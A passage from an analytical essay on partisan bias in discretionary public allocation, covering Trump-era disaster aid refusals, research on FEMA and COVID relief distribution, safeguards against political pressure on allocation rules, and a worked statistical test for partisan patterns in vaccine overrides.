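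Trump ended that pattern in April 2025, when he refused aid to Washington state. FEMA had documented $34 million in damage there, more than twice the $14.5 million threshold. By March 2026, he had refused nine requests that met the threshold. Six came from states with a Democratic governor and two Democratic senators, two from states with mixed leadership and one from a Republican-led state, Nebraska.

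The size of the partisan gap in all of Trump's disaster decisions depends on how one sorts the states. *Trump approves 80% of GOP disaster aid — and 60% for Democrats* (Lieb and Wildeman, 2026) sorts them by the governor's party. An analysis by Andrew Rumbach of the Urban Institute, reported in AP's *Trump again rejects Colorado amid accusations of playing politics with disaster aid* (2026), sorts them by the 2024 presidential vote. Frank used only states where one party held the governorship and both Senate seats.

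| States sorted by | Approved, Republican side | Approved, Democratic side | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's party | 80% | About 60% | Lieb and Wildeman, July 2026 |
| Presidential vote in 2024 | Nearly 84% | About 42% | AP, April 2026 |
| Governor and both senators | 89% | 23% | Frank, March 2026 |

Frank's method gives the most extreme figure partly because it leaves out the mixed states. The 23% seems to represent about 3 approvals out of 13. The choice of measure also changes whether other presidents appear partisan. In his second term, Barack Obama approved 87% of requests from Democratic governors and 79% from Republican ones, but he approved the same share from states that had voted for him as from states that had voted against him.

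The White House denies any "politicization" and says that Trump reviews requests more thoroughly than his predecessors. MaryAnn Tierney, a former senior FEMA official, told Frank that she saw a policy of declaring fewer disasters. That could be a legitimate choice, since it would leave every state with more of the cost. But if it were the whole explanation, approvals should have fallen for states led by either party. In his first term, Trump approved 93% of requests from Democratic-led states and 89% from Republican-led ones. In his second, the rate for Democratic-led states fell to 23%, while the rate for Republican-led states stayed at 89%.

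Rumbach told AP that he had not concluded there was clear political bias, because there had been only about 60 requests and some states might have made weak cases. The small number is the less convincing reason, because if the requests were split evenly between the two groups, a gap between 84% and 42% would be more than three times the usual chance variation. Weak applications are harder to rule out, except where FEMA had already confirmed the damage. In July 2026, Trump refused four Democratic-led states $227 million in aid after a snowstorm (Frank, 2026, *Trump denies disaster aid for four Democratic-led states*). FEMA's regional offices had found that states met the criteria, according to a later article by Frank (2026).

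Trump's refusals of aid are legal, because federal law leaves the decision to the president and courts cannot review it. The same law requires officials to distribute aid in an "equitable and impartial manner", as the research group CEPR points out, but it gives no guidance on the president's choice. The refusals were poorly explained, with little published reasoning beyond the statement that aid was "not warranted". When announcing approvals, Trump has also mentioned how often he won the state. This is strong evidence of a partisan pattern and some evidence of a partisan motive, although no court or official audit has made a finding.

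### Where officials use their discretion

The imbalance under Trump is unusually large, but smaller ones existed long before him. In *Political Disaster*, Reeves examined declarations from 1981 to 2004 and found that a highly competitive state could expect twice as many as an uncompetitive one. Need was still the best predictor of a declaration "bar none", Reeves told Harvard Magazine in *The Politics of Disaster*, and politics mattered when the need was marginal.

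Hurricanes provide a cleaner comparison because they strike at random. *Disastrous Discretion* (Schneider and Kunze, 2025) examined all hurricane strikes on the United States from 1965 to 2018. It found no bias after very strong or weak hurricanes, but after medium ones, areas governed by the president's party received up to twice as many disaster declarations. Presidents apparently cannot refuse a devastated city or justify helping an undamaged one, so they have most room for favouritism in between. With a ventilator score or a vaccine formula, it is probably also easiest to favour a patient or county just below the cut-off.

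Bias can also enter before a politician sees the file. Farkas and Kim (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, studied the lists of counties that FEMA staff had marked as needing help in 133 flood disasters. They compared the lists with a computer model of river flow, which gave them a measure of flooding that no official had influenced. In an average flood, a county whose support for the president was one standard deviation lower was 4 percentage points less likely to be on the list. The difference disappeared in the most severe floods.

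This bias can arise without anyone contacting the staff, because they can guess what the president would like. It was significantly smaller when a career civil servant ran the regional office than when a political appointee did. The sample includes only disasters that a president eventually declared, so it cannot be used to measure bias in the requests that failed.

Legislators can build an advantage into the formula itself. *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds* (Clemens and Veuger, 2021) compares four laws that sent COVID-19 relief to American state and local governments. After Democrats won control of Congress and the presidency in 2021, a state with an entirely Democratic delegation in Congress gained about $300 per resident compared with an entirely Republican one. One reason was that the 2020 law relied on population to divide general relief, while the 2021 law used unemployment,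 which was higher in Democratic-leaning states. Education money, which mostly followed the number of pupils, did not shift.

Unemployment is a sensible measure of need, so the new formula could pass all the tests except perhaps the one about party interest. Clemens and Veuger also attribute much of the $300 to the size of the package, which was about $500 billion when available estimates suggested a need for at most $200 billion. The larger distortion was unrelated to party and favored small states, which have more members of Congress per resident. Across the four laws, each additional member per million residents was associated with about $670 more aid per person.

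Evidence about vaccines themselves is weaker. In *Politics of COVID-19 vaccination in Japan*, Kikuchi, Ishihara and Kohno (2023) compared first-dose rates in Japan's 47 prefectures about a month before the 2021 general election. Rates ranged from 56% to 68%, and going from no governing-party seats to all of them was associated with a rate about 3 percentage points higher. In 79 towns and cities in three prefectures, having a governing-party representative was associated with a rate about 3.6 points higher. The researchers say they found a correlation and do not know what explains it. They measured vaccinations, not deliveries, so governing-party voters may have been keener to get vaccinated.

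### Pressure that leaves no override behind

An official can get the result she wants without overriding the algorithm. She can replace its advisers, adjust its weights or data, redefine who is eligible, or persuade a staff member to request a change as if it were their own idea. She can also delay a decision. By March 2026, Trump had taken an average of 80 days to decide requests from Democratic-led states and 39 days to decide those from Republican-led states.

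Each route has a possible safeguard, and each safeguard costs something:

| Route | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing advisers until they agree | Fixed terms, with removal only for listed causes | A poor adviser may stay for years |
| Changing weights or data | Publishing each area's share under the old and new versions first | A few days' delay, and time for the losers to lobby |
| Redefining eligibility | Outside review of the new definition | Some supplies will have gone before the review ends |
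| Getting staff to make the request | Written directions and a log of contacts | Staff time, and a temptation to use private phones |
| Leaving a request unanswered | A deadline, after which the algorithm's recommendation stands | Rushed decisions in a busy week |

Fixed terms matter most where ministers can dismiss their advisers at will, as the American health secretary can after the *Braidwood* ruling. But fixed terms also let a departing government leave its supporters in place. Staggering the terms so that one or two end each year reduces that risk.

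Redefining eligibility is often legitimate. A council that Trump appointed has recommended new criteria for disaster aid, including a minimum that states would have to spend each year before qualifying. Lieb and Wildeman note that the changes could reduce the number of disaster declarations. States may dislike this, but they would know the criteria in advance, and Texas and California would face the same ones. An outside reviewer should look more closely at a definition that officials introduce during an emergency and that suits one place unusually well.

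In the model state plan, the allocation director decides exceptions for sites and shipments. A legislator might call her to say that a clinic in his district has run out of vaccine. He may be right, and forbidding such calls would cut her off from useful information. She could write down who called, when, about which site and what he wanted, then ask the clinic to file the same request as any other clinic. A governor who wants a shipment moved would have to put the direction and the reason in writing. The plan gives the governor no power to order the move, so the director could refuse, and the written direction would be on file.

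The department should publish the contact log within a fixed time, such as seven days. It may need a short delay to protect patients' privacy or stop thieves from learning where a shipment is going. Without a limit, somebody could hold back an embarrassing entry until after an election.

A contact log would not have caught the bias Farkas and Kim found if staff were acting on their own guesses. The department could copy their method and compare staff requests with a measure staff do not control, such as the amount of virus in each county's sewage. It could also have career officials sign the requests. That would make it harder for a newly elected government to carry out its policies if career staff disagreed with them, so the governor should keep her power to propose a change to the general rule.

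Heath recommends "forced dissent" in emergency decisions. A department could do this by assigning one committee member to argue against each major override. The argument may take only ten minutes, but it can become a formality if the same person makes it every week. Recording the objection would also show outsiders that members had a real chance to disagree, which the unanimous summaries from COVAX's independent group did not.

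Reviews after the fact usually begin when the losing side complains. In May 2026, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked GAO, Congress's audit agency, to examine the disaster decisions. The president's supporters can easily dismiss a request from his opponents as partisan. A state could avoid this by making a review automatic whenever the numbers pass a preset limit.

### Testing 60 overrides for a partisan pattern

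Suppose half of a state's equally needy vaccination sites are in districts held by the governing party. Over a year, the department grants 60 overrides in favour of particular sites, and 45 of them go to those districts.

If party made no difference, each override would be like a coin toss. The expected number for governing-party districts would be 60 × 0.5 = 30, and the standard deviation, which measures how far such a count typically strays by chance, would be √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.9. The actual count of 45 is nearly four standard deviations above the expected one. A fair coin would give 45 or more heads in 60 tosses about once in 15,000 attempts. Even if an auditor tested 100 departments, the chance of finding a gap this large in either direction by luck would be about 1%.

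This is ample reason to investigate, and a state could reasonably start a review at three standard deviations, or 42 overrides out of 60. The result does not prove that anyone intended to help the governing party, because the calculation assumes several things that may be false.

Comparing the number of approvals on each side assumes that both sides asked equally often. If governing-party districts made 90 requests and the others made 30, and the department approved half of each, there would be 45 approvals and 15 without any bias in the decisions. The auditor would then want to know why the others asked so rarely. They may have had fewer problems, or they may have learned that asking was pointless. For the same reason, a count of refusals alone is hard to interpret. The American Prospect (2026) reports a watchdog's tally of 27 refused disaster requests, 17 of them from Democratic states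 and five from Republican ones, but the tally does not include how many requests each side made.

The calculation also treats the overrides as 60 separate decisions. If the department made only 15 decisions, each covering four neighbouring sites, the standard deviation would be 4 × √(15 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.7. The gap would then be just under two standard deviations, and a gap that large happens by chance about one time in 20. A single power cut that ruined vaccine across one region could produce much of the pattern.

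The sites may also differ in need. Governing-party districts might be more rural, with older freezers and longer delivery routes. The auditor should compare sites with similar problems and look separately at the borderline cases, where the hurricane study found the bias. Suppose 24 of the 60 overrides met an obvious need, and 12 of those went to governing-party districts. The other 36 were borderline, and 33 of those went to governing-party districts. For the borderline group, the expected number is 18 and the standard deviation is 3, so the gap is five standard deviations. In this example, taking need into account makes the pattern more suspicious.

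To establish motive, investigators need evidence about particular decisions. They could look for pairs of sites that reported the same problem in the same week, where the department helped one and refused the other, and ask whoever made the decision to explain the difference. They may find in the contact log that a legislator called about one of the sites, or in emails that staff wrote the reason after making the decision. An innocent explanation should also fit the refusals, which officials rarely prepare to defend.

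A normal result does not rule out favouritism by the department. If 33 of the 60 overrides had gone to governing-party districts, the gap would have been less than one standard deviation, but three of them could still have been favours. The test detects repeated favouritism, but it would never detect a short list of names like the one in Manatee County.
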